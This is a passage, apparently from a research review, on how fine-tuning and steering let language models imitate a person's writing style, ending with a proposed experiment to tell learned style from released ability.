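Fine-tuning produced the most convincing imitations, but it needs the most text, and the imitations were of published authors whom the model may already have known. Evidence on private people is much weaker. Steering needs little of their writing, but its gains in style are small or uncertain. Fine-tuning doesn't always work either. In the study by Pagan and colleagues, it did little to make social media replies more human. Chatbot users can't steer or amplify a model unless its developer offers the option, because both methods need access to the model's internal activity or its scores for each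 token.

None of the style studies trains a model on one person's writing and tests whether it can imitate another's. Researchers could fine-tune one copy of a post-trained model on the user's old emails, another on other people's emails and a third on a chatbot's emails. They would give each copy the same five emails by the user and have it write a sixth in the user's style. If the copy trained on other people imitated the user nearly as well as the one trained on the user, and the chatbot-trained copy did not, fine-tuning would have released an ability to imitate. If only the copy trained on the user improved, it would have learned that person's style from the training emails. Researchers would also need to give the base model the same test, to see whether it could imitate people before post-training.
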